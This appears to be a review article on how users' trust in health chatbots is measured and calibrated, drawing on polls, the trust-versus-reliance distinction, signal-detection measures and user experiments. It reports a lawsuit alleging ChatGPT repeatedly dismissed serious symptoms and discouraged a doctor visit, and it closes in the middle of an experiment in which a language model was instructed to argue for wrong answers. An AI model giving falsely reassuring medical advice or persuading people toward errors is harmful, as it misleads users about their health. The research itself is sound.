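# Trust calibration in health chatbots: what raises or lowers users' trust, and whether it helps them tell good advice from bad

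## What it means to trust a health chatbot

A health chatbot is any conversational program that people ask about their health. Examples include ChatGPT, when someone types in a symptom, and a bot that a clinic built to answer questions about vaccines. Most users have no good way to check the answers, so it is important that they trust the program about as much as its reliability warrants. Researchers call this calibration. They have used experiments, surveys and interviews to study what raises or lowers people's trust in health chatbots, and whether those changes in trust help people tell good advice from bad.

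Older health chatbots run on scripts. Their makers write the questions, the replies a user may choose and the branches between them, so a doctor can read every possible answer before the bot goes live. Most newer ones run on large language models, programs that compose a new reply each time using patterns from vast amounts of text. Users can ask any question in any wording, and usually nobody reviews the answer before they see it. Some answers are fluent but false, an error researchers call hallucination.

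Many people now use general assistants as health chatbots. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report for the polling company Gallup that 61% of people who used AI for health had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% had used AI tools inside web search. General assistants have also become harder to distinguish from medical products. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), US users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT's health section, which opened in July 2026.

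### How many people use one

About a third of American adults take health questions to a chatbot. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for advice on their physical or mental health in the past year (cited in Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from June, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Gallup's figure from late 2025 is lower, at 25%, but it covers only the previous 30 days (PBS, 2026).

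Use is growing quickly. In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Younger people are still the most likely to use it (44% of adults under 30 in the Pew survey, compared with 17% of those 65 and over). However, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports some of the biggest recent increases among people aged 45 and older.

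The worldwide numbers are much larger, but they come from an interested party. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sends a health prompt each week, and more than 40 million do so every day. The company counted these from its own message data, and its report argues for wider use of AI in medicine. By July, CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* put the weekly number in the hundreds of millions.

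A quarter of the adults in the Pew survey use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, a fifth to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In that last case, a wrong answer can mean that a clinician never sees the problem.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

A man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has back pain and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. The chatbot should tell him not to without first asking a doctor or pharmacist, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. His opinion of the chatbot is distinct from whether he then takes the ibuprofen.

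In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and other machines, Lee and See (2004) strictly separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as a person's sense that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Drawing on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow.

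Other scholars define trust as something closer to an intention. In the most widely used definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Lee and See object that intentions and actions also depend on workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the machine. A researcher who infers trust from what people do will count the effects of those factors as trust.

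The man with the bad back could rely on a chatbot without trusting it. Suppose he thinks chatbots are unreliable, but his doctor's office is closed until Monday, no pharmacy nearby is open, and he has nobody else to ask. The chatbot tells him one ibuprofen will be fine, and he takes it. He would score low on a trust questionnaire even though he relied completely on the answer. Someone who thinks highly of a chatbot can also ignore its advice because they were able to reach their sister, who is a nurse.

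His situation is common enough. Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 16% had turned to AI because they could not access a provider and 14% because they could not pay for a visit. In KFF's March poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they lacked a regular provider or an appointment. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, but it counts only nine hours of the day as clinic hours, so most conversations would fall outside them even if use were spread evenly across the day.

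Gallup's figures also give some indication of how often trust and reliance diverge. Fourteen per cent of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past month because of what the AI told them. Only 4% strongly trusted the information, so most of those who skipped a visit did not strongly trust it. The published figures don't show how many of them distrusted it. A third of recent users did, but another third trusted it at least somewhat, and everyone who skipped a visit could be in that group.

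The level of trust a survey finds depends on how it asks the question. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted such tools a great deal or a fair amount, about twice the 33% Gallup found. Part of the gap is probably because Gallup let respondents say they neither trusted nor distrusted the information, and a third chose that answer.

### Three beliefs behind the attitude

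Most trust scales, which are questionnaires that score trust, measure three beliefs. Competence is the belief that the chatbot knows what it is doing. Honesty, or integrity, is the belief that its statements are sincere and that it does not hide its limitations. Goodwill is the belief that it serves the user's interests. All three are older than computers in medicine. The definitions of trust that Lee and See collected include two from the sociologist Bernard Barber, the expectation of technically competent performance and the expectation that others will put one's interests above their own. They also include the psychologist Julian Rotter's, the expectation that one can rely on another's word.

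For the ibuprofen question, competence means getting the facts about warfarin right. Honesty would mean admitting the answer's limits, such as its assumption of a normal dose and healthy kidneys. Goodwill fits a chatbot less easily, because a program has no interests to set aside. People may still see goodwill in it because they tend to respond socially to technology, or they may be thinking of the company that runs it.

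People's beliefs about a chatbot's answers can differ sharply from their beliefs about the company behind it. They can think it interprets blood tests well, for example, and still worry about what happens to their results. KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Among adults who had entered such information, 65% were concerned about its privacy.

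The mix of beliefs in a trust score matters for calibration because competence bears most directly on whether the ibuprofen answer is right. A friendlier manner might raise people's belief in a chatbot's goodwill, and so their total trust score, without changing the accuracy of its answers.

### Calibration, overreliance and acceptance

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the chatbot is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. In their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Yarza Navarro-Schär, in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, describes both errors among users of medical AI and notes that people often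 come to trust a system too little after seeing it fail.

The matching terms for behaviour are overreliance, which means following wrong advice, and underreliance, which means rejecting right advice. If the chatbot approves the ibuprofen and the man takes it, he has overrelied. If it warns him against the ibuprofen and he takes it anyway, because it has never hurt him before, he has underrelied. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and not following wrong advice.

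A user's trust can match a chatbot's reliability overall and still be misplaced on individual answers. Suppose a chatbot gets drug interactions right 95 times in 100, and a user trusts it to that degree. Her trust is well calibrated overall, but she will still follow the five wrong answers unless something about them makes her pause. One case of overreliance therefore does not prove overtrust. Lee and See use two terms for finer kinds of matching. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function that deserves it. A user with high specificity might rely on a chatbot to explain what warfarin does but go elsewhere for the dose.

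Acceptance is different again, and means willingness to use a system or keep using it. Researchers often measure it by asking people about their "intention to use" the system. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies whose outcomes included intention to use, actual use, trust, reliance and verification, and found that researchers did not define or measure these consistently. A pleasant, popular chatbot that approves ibuprofen for people on warfarin would score well on acceptance, even though users who followed its advice would be following bad advice.

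### Why health is a hard case

People often can't find out quickly whether health advice was good, the way they can with a restaurant tip. Users may also lack the medical knowledge to verify a chatbot's answer, and Zhou and colleagues argue that the real decision may therefore be whether to bring a given question to a chatbot at all. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Among regular users, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of people who use AI for health occasionally or never, but KFF did not test whether that confidence was justified.

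The form of the answer adds to the difficulty. A web search returns several pages, and any disagreement between them is a warning, but a chatbot gives only one reply. Alon and Levkovich describe how this shifts people's attention to qualities of the reply itself, such as its clarity, coherence and how sure it sounds. A wrong answer about ibuprofen can still be clear and coherent and sound sure.

Users often find out late, if at all, whether a chatbot's advice was good, and the outcome can mislead them. A man on warfarin who takes ibuprofen for three days on a chatbot's advice may feel fine, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding but doesn't always cause it. He will probably conclude that the chatbot was right. Somebody who goes to hospital with chest pain on a chatbot's advice and is told nothing is wrong may conclude that the chatbot was wrong, although going was sensible. A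 doctor could correct these mistakes, but only 58% of people who had used AI for physical health, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health, told KFF that they later followed up with one.

Wrongly advising against a drug and wrongly allowing it also do different harm. The man has a bad night with his back if the chatbot wrongly tells him not to take ibuprofen, but he could end up with a bleeding stomach if it wrongly says he can. Advising against a drug is not always the safer error, though. If someone asks whether to stop taking warfarin because of a nosebleed, telling them to stop for a while may sound cautious but could lead to a stroke.

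Two reported cases illustrate how relying on a chatbot for health advice could harm or help. A pastor in Florida is suing OpenAI and alleges, in Yarza Navarro-Schär's summary, that ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The second case comes from OpenAI's own report, which naturally features successes. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of a dangerous rise in blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother's blood pressure reading supported the warning, and she went to hospital and recovered most of her sight.

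In both accounts, someone trusted the chatbot's interpretation of the symptoms over that of the people nearby. The first decision was disastrous, if the allegations are true, but the second may have saved an eye. Advice to trust chatbots less would have helped the pastor but harmed Santoso's mother.

### Two kinds of lever

Designers can change two kinds of chatbot features that might affect users' trust. Some apply equally to every answer, such as a persona (the chatbot's name, picture, title and manner), a warm tone, a human voice, or the brief notice that AI can make mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues describe as common in current products. The notice, for example, looks the same beside a correct answer about ibuprofen as beside a dangerous one. Other features give information about a particular answer, such as a statement that the chatbot is unsure about a specific drug combination or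 a link to the warfarin leaflet.

Lowering a user's trust in a chatbot does not necessarily improve her discernment, meaning her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user who cannot tell which are which follows 90% of the answers, 72 right and 18 wrong. The designers then add a stern general warning, and she follows only 60%, still without telling them apart. She now follows 12 wrong answers, six fewer than before, and 48 right ones, 24 fewer. She is better off if the wrong answers were dangerous and the right ones trivial, but probably worse off if the right ones included advice to go to hospital when she needed to.

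A measure that affects trust in all answers alike can still help users tell good advice from bad if it changes what they do next. For example, a warning that sends the man with the bad back to the leaflet in his warfarin box would help him catch the wrong answer and keep the right one, though he would be using the leaflet to tell them apart. Measures that apply to particular answers help only under certain conditions. An expression of doubt must appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and a link must lead to a page that is relevant to the question and that the user opens.

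## How calibration is measured

To find out whether a warning or a persona improves calibration, researchers need a measure of trust or reliance and a record of which answers were right. Many studies collect only the measure of trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed a small sample of six empirical studies of AI advice in risky settings. Most treated trust as an attitude or as a predictor of adoption, and none formally analyzed calibration. In one of the six, participants' trust ratings fell by more than their reliance did after they saw the AI make mistakes, so a questionnaire alone would have overstated the change in their reliance.

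### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are inexpensive and are the most direct way to learn what people believe about a chatbot's honesty or goodwill. The Trust in AI Scale, for example, has 30 items in six groups. Researchers often also give participants a short "propensity to trust" scale before they see the system, to separate their general readiness to trust technology from their reaction to the chatbot.

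A trust score depends on the items in the scale. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a 13-item scale for online health information that includes statements such as "The structure of the information is clear". A wrong answer could score well on that item if it were clearly organized.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary people distinguish between trust and related judgments. They showed 418 adults in the UK 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI classifier's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that most influenced the result. For each image, participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. In theory these differ, because trust is the user's own state, trustworthiness is a property of the system, and accuracy is only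 one part of trustworthiness.

Participants barely distinguished between the three ratings. The correlation was 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 between trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and 0.87 between trust and estimated accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study may have encouraged this by paying a bonus for the best accuracy estimates, which gave people a reason to think about accuracy throughout. A skin classifier also has no name or tone of voice, so users have little basis for judging its goodwill. The ratings might correlate less closely for a warm, chatty program. Still, a researcher who asks lay users a single question about "trust" can't assume that their answers measure something other than perceived accuracy.

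Ventura and colleagues then measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the classifier's performance, so they had to choose a measure of performance. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real melanomas that the classifier catches. Average case-by-case trust was closest to the classifier's accuracy on the cases people had seen, but scores on the 30-item questionnaire were mostly closest to recall. The researchers suspect these matches may be due to chance. The choice of measure still matters to patients because a classifier can be right about most moles and miss many melanomas.

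A distance score can also change without any change in the user. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the classifier did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 6% of the variation in participants' raw trust ratings but about 31% of the variation in their distance from the classifier's performance. What they had read beforehand about the classifier's limitations explained far less of the variation in distance. The researchers conclude that people picked up on the quality of the predictions. Some probably did, but part of the increase occurs because the distance is calculated from the classifier's performance. A participant who leaves her slider at 70 throughout looks well calibrated if the classifier gets 70% of her cases right and badly calibrated if it gets 50% right, even if she hasn't noticed how well it is doing.

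### What people do with the advice

Researchers get closer to behaviour when they show people advice and ask whether they would follow it. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of chatbot conversations, half of them with planted errors, and asked for a yes or no on whether they would follow the advice. The researchers call this a behavioural measure, but it is closer to a stated intention because nobody treated a patient based on their answers. Still, the method lets researchers test responses to dangerous advice without anyone acting on it, and they know exactly which advice is wrong.

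Asking users whether they would follow a chatbot's advice doesn't measure whether the advice changed their minds. For example, a man on warfarin who already knows he should avoid ibuprofen will say he'd follow the chatbot's advice to avoid it, but he would have avoided it anyway.

In the judge-advisor task, people answer a question, see the advice, and then answer again. When the first answer differs from the advice, researchers can see how much the advice influenced the second. For numerical questions, they often compute the "weight of advice", which is how far the person moved toward the advice as a share of the gap between it and their first answer. If someone would wait five days before seeing a doctor about a fever, the chatbot says three, and they settle on four, the weight is 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether three days was good advice, so researchers still have to score right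 and wrong advice separately.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured reliance on AI advice using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and spotting false headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's own judgment, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Rejecting correct advice (underreliance) was therefore a more common failure than accepting wrong advice.

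Those figures may not carry over to health chatbots. The AI systems in these datasets gave a label or a probability without a fluent written explanation, and some of the participants were specialists with firm opinions. Someone who has never heard of an interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen has no initial answer to stick to. The task itself may also reduce overreliance. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overrelied less when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, so participants in a judge-advisor study might be more careful than they would be at home.

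Neither method leaves much room for checking, which is often the most sensible response to a doubtful answer. Researchers can log whether participants open a linked source, run a search or rephrase the question. They can also ask about checking in surveys, as KFF did when it asked whether people had later followed up with a doctor, but the answers depend on memory. The motive for checking is often unclear, since a user might open the warfarin leaflet because she doubts the chatbot or because she believes it and wants more detail. To measure calibration, it is useful to know whether people check wrong answers more often than right ones and what they decide afterwards.

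### Eye movements, heartbeat and skin

Researchers can use physiological sensors to study reactions that people do not report. Sun and colleagues brought 40 people, most of them under 35, into a laboratory to read 12 answers to health questions. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and sensors recorded their heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature. After each answer, the participants filled in the 13-item trust scale.

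The researchers then trained machine-learning models on these signals and tested them on people whose data the models had not seen. The best model using gaze alone sorted trust scores into high and low with 73% accuracy, where guessing would get about half right. Adding the heart and skin data did not improve that accuracy. It did help predict the exact score, but even the best model explained only about a third of the variation. No single heart or skin measure correlated with trust, but some gaze measures did. People who trusted an answer more tended to look longer at the label naming its source, and people who trusted it less tended to move their eyes around the rating scale more.

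Bodily signals are also hard to interpret. Skin temperature was higher when the label named AI as the source. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign of arousal or stress in their results section, but as a sign of lower arousal and stress in their discussion. They also warn against treating such signals as direct indicators of trust.

The experiment can't show whether trust was calibrated, because it included no deliberately wrong answers. The models were also trained to predict questionnaire scores, so at best they could estimate how a person would answer the questionnaire. Eye tracking is more useful for recording how people read, such as whether they looked at a source label, which they may not remember accurately.

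### Four follow rates

Once researchers know which answers were right and which ones people followed, they can calculate four rates. Wadhwa and colleagues define them as follows, where the vertical bar means "given that the answer was":

- Pr(follow) is the share of all answers that people follow.
- Pr(follow | correct) is the share of right answers that they follow.
- Pr(follow | incorrect) is the share of wrong answers that they follow, or their rate of overreliance.
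- The difference, Pr(follow | correct) − Pr(follow | incorrect), is what Wadhwa and colleagues call "calibrated trust", although it measures reliance.

Pr(follow) depends partly on how many errors the researchers planted. Someone who follows 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones will follow 92% of all answers if the chatbot is right 80% of the time. If half the answers are wrong, the same person will follow 87.5%.

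The rates at which users follow right and wrong answers don't have that problem, but either one can mislead by itself. A user can avoid all overreliance by rejecting everything, or never miss good advice by accepting everything. Subtracting the rate for wrong answers from the rate for right answers takes both into account. The result is 0 for someone who follows right and wrong answers equally often and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes, but it can rise or fall even when users have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

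### Separating discernment from the threshold

Signal detection theory avoids this problem. Psychologists have long used it to study memory, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch an AI system's mistakes. In the version for advice, each answer seems more or less convincing to the user. Right answers seem more convincing than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap, like two overlapping bell curves. The user follows any answer that seems convincing enough to pass her threshold.

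Discernment is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Researchers call it d' ("d-prime") and calculate it from the two follow rates:

d' = z(follow rate for correct answers) − z(follow rate for incorrect answers)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A d' of 0 means that the user can't tell right from wrong at all. The threshold has its own formula:

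c = −½ × [z(follow rate for correct answers) + z(follow rate for incorrect answers)]

A negative c means the user accepts advice easily, and a positive c means she is hard to convince. Berger and colleagues found that when people disagreed with the AI, they took its advice on average 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d' of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so those users were both poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any.

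In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) illustrate a change of threshold with Higham's experience of marking essays. He had taught in Canada, where an average essay got about 70%, and then moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He lowered his marks, but his view of which essays were good and which were poor did not change.

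In this invented example, a health chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. In the first row, User A sees the answers with no warning or signal. In the second, she sees the same answers under a blanket warning that AI can make mistakes. In the third, she gets a useful signal about each answer instead of the warning.

| Situation | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Difference | d' | c | Mistakes |
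|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 76 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 20 |
| Blanket warning | 48 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 38 |
| Useful signal | 72 | 4 | 0.70 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 12 |

The blanket warning doubles User A's difference score, from 0.15 to 0.30, but her d' is still about 0.8, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at the difference score would miss this and report that the warning had improved calibration. Without the warning, her threshold was so low that she followed nearly every answer, so both follow rates were close to 100% and could differ little. The warning moved her threshold to the middle, where the two rates differ more. With d' fixed at 0.8, the difference can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.31, depending only on the threshold.

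This happened in an experiment that Higham and colleagues reanalysed. About 1,200 people rated the reliability of true and false social media posts before and after playing *Bad News*, a game meant to protect players against misinformation. Ratings fell for both kinds of post but fell further for the false ones, so the difference score improved. Higham and colleagues then used a measure of discernment that barely changes when the threshold moves. On its scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it. The players had mostly become more sceptical of all the posts. They were judging news, not health advice, but a difference score has the same weakness for both.

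The area under the ROC curve requires graded ratings, such as how likely someone is to follow an answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Each point on the scale is a separate threshold. A yes-or-no study has only one threshold, so its d' depends on the assumption that the two bell curves have the same width.

Testing each person on only a few answers also causes problems. If someone follows every right answer, her rate is 1 and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds half a response to the count and one to the total. This keeps d' finite but doesn't make up for having too little data. A participant who sees two right and two wrong answers and judges all four perfectly gets a corrected d' of about 1.9, lower than the imperfect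 user in the last row of the table. Studies that show each person only a few answers therefore provide little information about individual discernment.

### When a blanket warning is worth it

Without a warning, User A rejects 4 right answers and follows 16 wrong ones, a total of 20 mistakes. She would have made the same number by following all 100 answers. With the blanket warning, she rejects 32 right answers and follows 6 wrong ones, a total of 38 mistakes.

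But some mistakes are more harmful than others. With the warning, she follows 10 fewer wrong answers but rejects 28 more right ones. The warning therefore does more good than harm if following a wrong answer is more than 2.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (28 divided by 10).

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best threshold for following a decision aid depends on how good or bad each outcome is. For a chatbot, it also depends on how often the answers are right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, User A should follow nearly every answer, because four in five are right and she is poor at spotting the wrong one. If following a wrong answer is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, her best threshold is the neutral one, where c is 0, which is close to her threshold after the warning.

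Sometimes people would do better with a lower threshold for accepting advice. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help they were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by taking more of its advice, even if they had become no better at telling good advice from bad.

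The useful signal in the table is better than the blanket warning, however harmful each kind of error is, because User A follows more right answers and fewer wrong ones. It is also better than no warning, unless rejecting a right answer does more than three times as much harm as following a wrong one.

### Why a cue has to differ between right and wrong answers

Before User A reads the blanket warning, the odds that any given answer is right are 80 to 20, or four to one. A cue changes those odds only if it appears more often on right answers than on wrong ones, or the reverse. The warning appears on every answer, so the odds for each remain four to one. Like any persona or tone that never varies, it can change her threshold but gives her no information about which answers are correct.

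Now suppose the chatbot marks 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones as "unsure". About 67% of the marked answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the unmarked ones. Without any medical knowledge, User A can follow all the unmarked answers and none of the marked ones. She will then follow 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones, as the last row of the table shows.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that people may make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

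A blanket warning can still improve discernment by prompting people to think harder or check the advice. Researchers could detect this in User A's follow rates. If she followed 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones after the warning, her d' would rise from 0.8 to about 1.3, meaning she had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If she followed 48 right answers and 6 wrong ones, as in the table, she would only have become harder to convince.

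## How well trust follows accuracy in ordinary use

People form opinions about how far to trust health chatbots before researchers add warnings or change a chatbot's persona. Whether that trust is too high or too low depends on how often the chatbots are right, and published accuracy figures vary widely.

### How accurate the answers are

GRIP's *Fake it ’til you make it* reports on a study that classed nearly half of health-related AI responses as "problematic". The label can cover incomplete answers as well as false ones, so the figure doesn't mean half the answers would lead someone to do the wrong thing. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians rate 150 answers from GPT-3, an early large language model, and counted 56% as highly accurate.

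A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, summarised in DHInsights' *Are AI chatbots worth it when patients aren’t getting the right answers?* (2026), compared what models can do alone with what people achieve using them. The researchers worked with physicians to write ten medical scenarios, and the physicians all agreed on the best course of action for each. On their own, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the condition in 94.9% of cases but recommended the right course of action in only 56.3%.

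Next, 1,298 people in the UK worked through the same scenarios. Each used one of the three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use to look up a health question. Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users also tended to underestimate how serious the condition was.

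The models lost much of their accuracy in conversation. Participants often left out details the models needed, and the models sometimes gave wrong information or focused on an irrelevant term. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per scenario, of which only 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, so they may have dropped some correct suggestions too.

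Well-calibrated trust matches how good a chatbot's answers are to questions as ordinary people ask them. Someone who has read that a model identifies 95% of conditions, and trusts it to that degree, could be trusting it far too much.

Newer models have since replaced all the ones named here and may not make as many errors. An outdated model matters less in experiments on whether people notice errors, because researchers need errors to show them, and many use an older model's mistakes or plant their own. These experiments measure what share of errors people accept, but not how many they would encounter at home. Even that share could change if newer models' remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

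### What people say about accuracy

*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 US adults in October 2025. Among those who ever got health information from chatbots, 18% called it extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat accurate, and 23% not too or not at all accurate. Among people who got information from doctors and other providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate, compared with 48% among those who got it from major health websites.

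The Pew and KFF polls may have found much the same opinion but divided the answers at different points. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount. Pew's 18% is much lower, but it rises to 76% when "somewhat accurate" answers are included. That answer may also be a fair description of the chatbots' accuracy.

People can find an answer useful without thinking it is very accurate. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who used chatbots for health considered the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% considered it not too or not at all helpful.

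People who use chatbots often view them much more favourably. In Pasquini and colleagues' survey, 45% of those who frequently got health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. KFF found that only 18% of adults who had not used AI for physical health advice trusted it for health information. Good experiences might explain these gaps, or people who already thought chatbots were accurate may use them more.

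Confidence in spotting false information is separate from trust in the source. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, compared with 61% for social media, 77% for family and friends, and 80% for a doctor or other provider. Yet in Pew's survey, only 7% of people who got health information from social media called it highly accurate. Someone who expects most health posts to be wrong may feel sure of spotting the false ones. In an earlier KFF poll, 56% of adults were not confident they could judge information from chatbots. Confidence may have grown since then, but the earlier question wasn't limited to health.

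### What people do with the advice

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, of whom only 63 had used chatbots for health information. Among those users, 48.4% said they had followed the advice and 19.4% said they had cross-checked it. With so few users, the 48.4% figure could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction from sampling error alone.

Participants were less likely to follow or check advice from chatbots than advice from search engines, health websites, forums and social media, although they trusted the sources about equally. Yun and Bickmore interpret the lower rate of following as caution, but cautious people would normally check more, and these users checked chatbots less. Some may have asked out of curiosity, with no decision to make. The survey didn't establish which advice was right, so there is no way to tell whether 48.4% was too high or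 too low.

KFF found that a much higher share, 58%, later followed up with a doctor, but some of them may have gone because the chatbot told them to or because they still felt ill, without mentioning what the chatbot had said.

### Whether people notice errors

Shekar and colleagues tested this with questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients. In the second of three experiments, 96 people each read ten questions, each with one reply. The reply came from a doctor or GPT-3, but participants were not told which. They judged whether each reply was valid and rated it on several five-point scales.

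| Reply | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Completeness | Tendency to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy replies only slightly lower than the high-accuracy ones. If calling a GPT-3 reply valid counts as accepting it, their d' was about 0.5 and their c about −1.4. They had some discernment, but their threshold was so low that they accepted nearly every reply. Their tendency to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of reply.

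The comparison with doctors is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Shekar and colleagues classed a reply as low accuracy if most of the four physicians answered "maybe" or worse when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these replies were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. Those physicians also knew that AI had written the replies. When six other physicians rated replies from GPT-3 and from doctors on HealthTap without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants who thought GPT-3 was about as good as those doctors may have been right.

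Unlike participants in that experiment, those in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) had a source to check against. They saw a patient's original hospital discharge instructions beside a GPT-4o version that was either faithful or contained altered medical details in three places. The first experiment involved 338 students from a business course, and the second 563 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In both, people trusted the faithful versions more on average.

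People who habitually relied on AI showed a smaller gap in trust between correct and incorrect versions. Ahmed and colleagues call this habit "learned dependency" and measured it with six statements about using AI for decisions and information. Dependency and trust were both scored on five-point scales. For each extra point of dependency, the trust gap shrank by 0.40 points among the students and 0.46 among the Mechanical Turk workers, which are large changes on a five-point scale. Bolding key passages, which the researchers hoped would help people compare the texts, made no significant difference.

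The researchers measured how much people depended on AI but did not vary it, so the experiments can't show that using AI makes people less careful. People who dislike checking details may instead come to depend on AI more. The result still raises concern about the frequent users in Pew's survey, who were more than three times as likely as other users to rate chatbots as highly accurate, because they may include many of the people least likely to notice an error. At home, they would usually have no original text to compare with the answer, so errors would be even harder to find.

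### What feedback changes

People could learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot if they found out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, none of which concerned health advice. Participants, who were psychology students in three of the four experiments, answered 30 two-option questions and then discussed five of them with a language model.

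The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In each of the first four conversations, a reliable adviser argued for the right answer and an unreliable one argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

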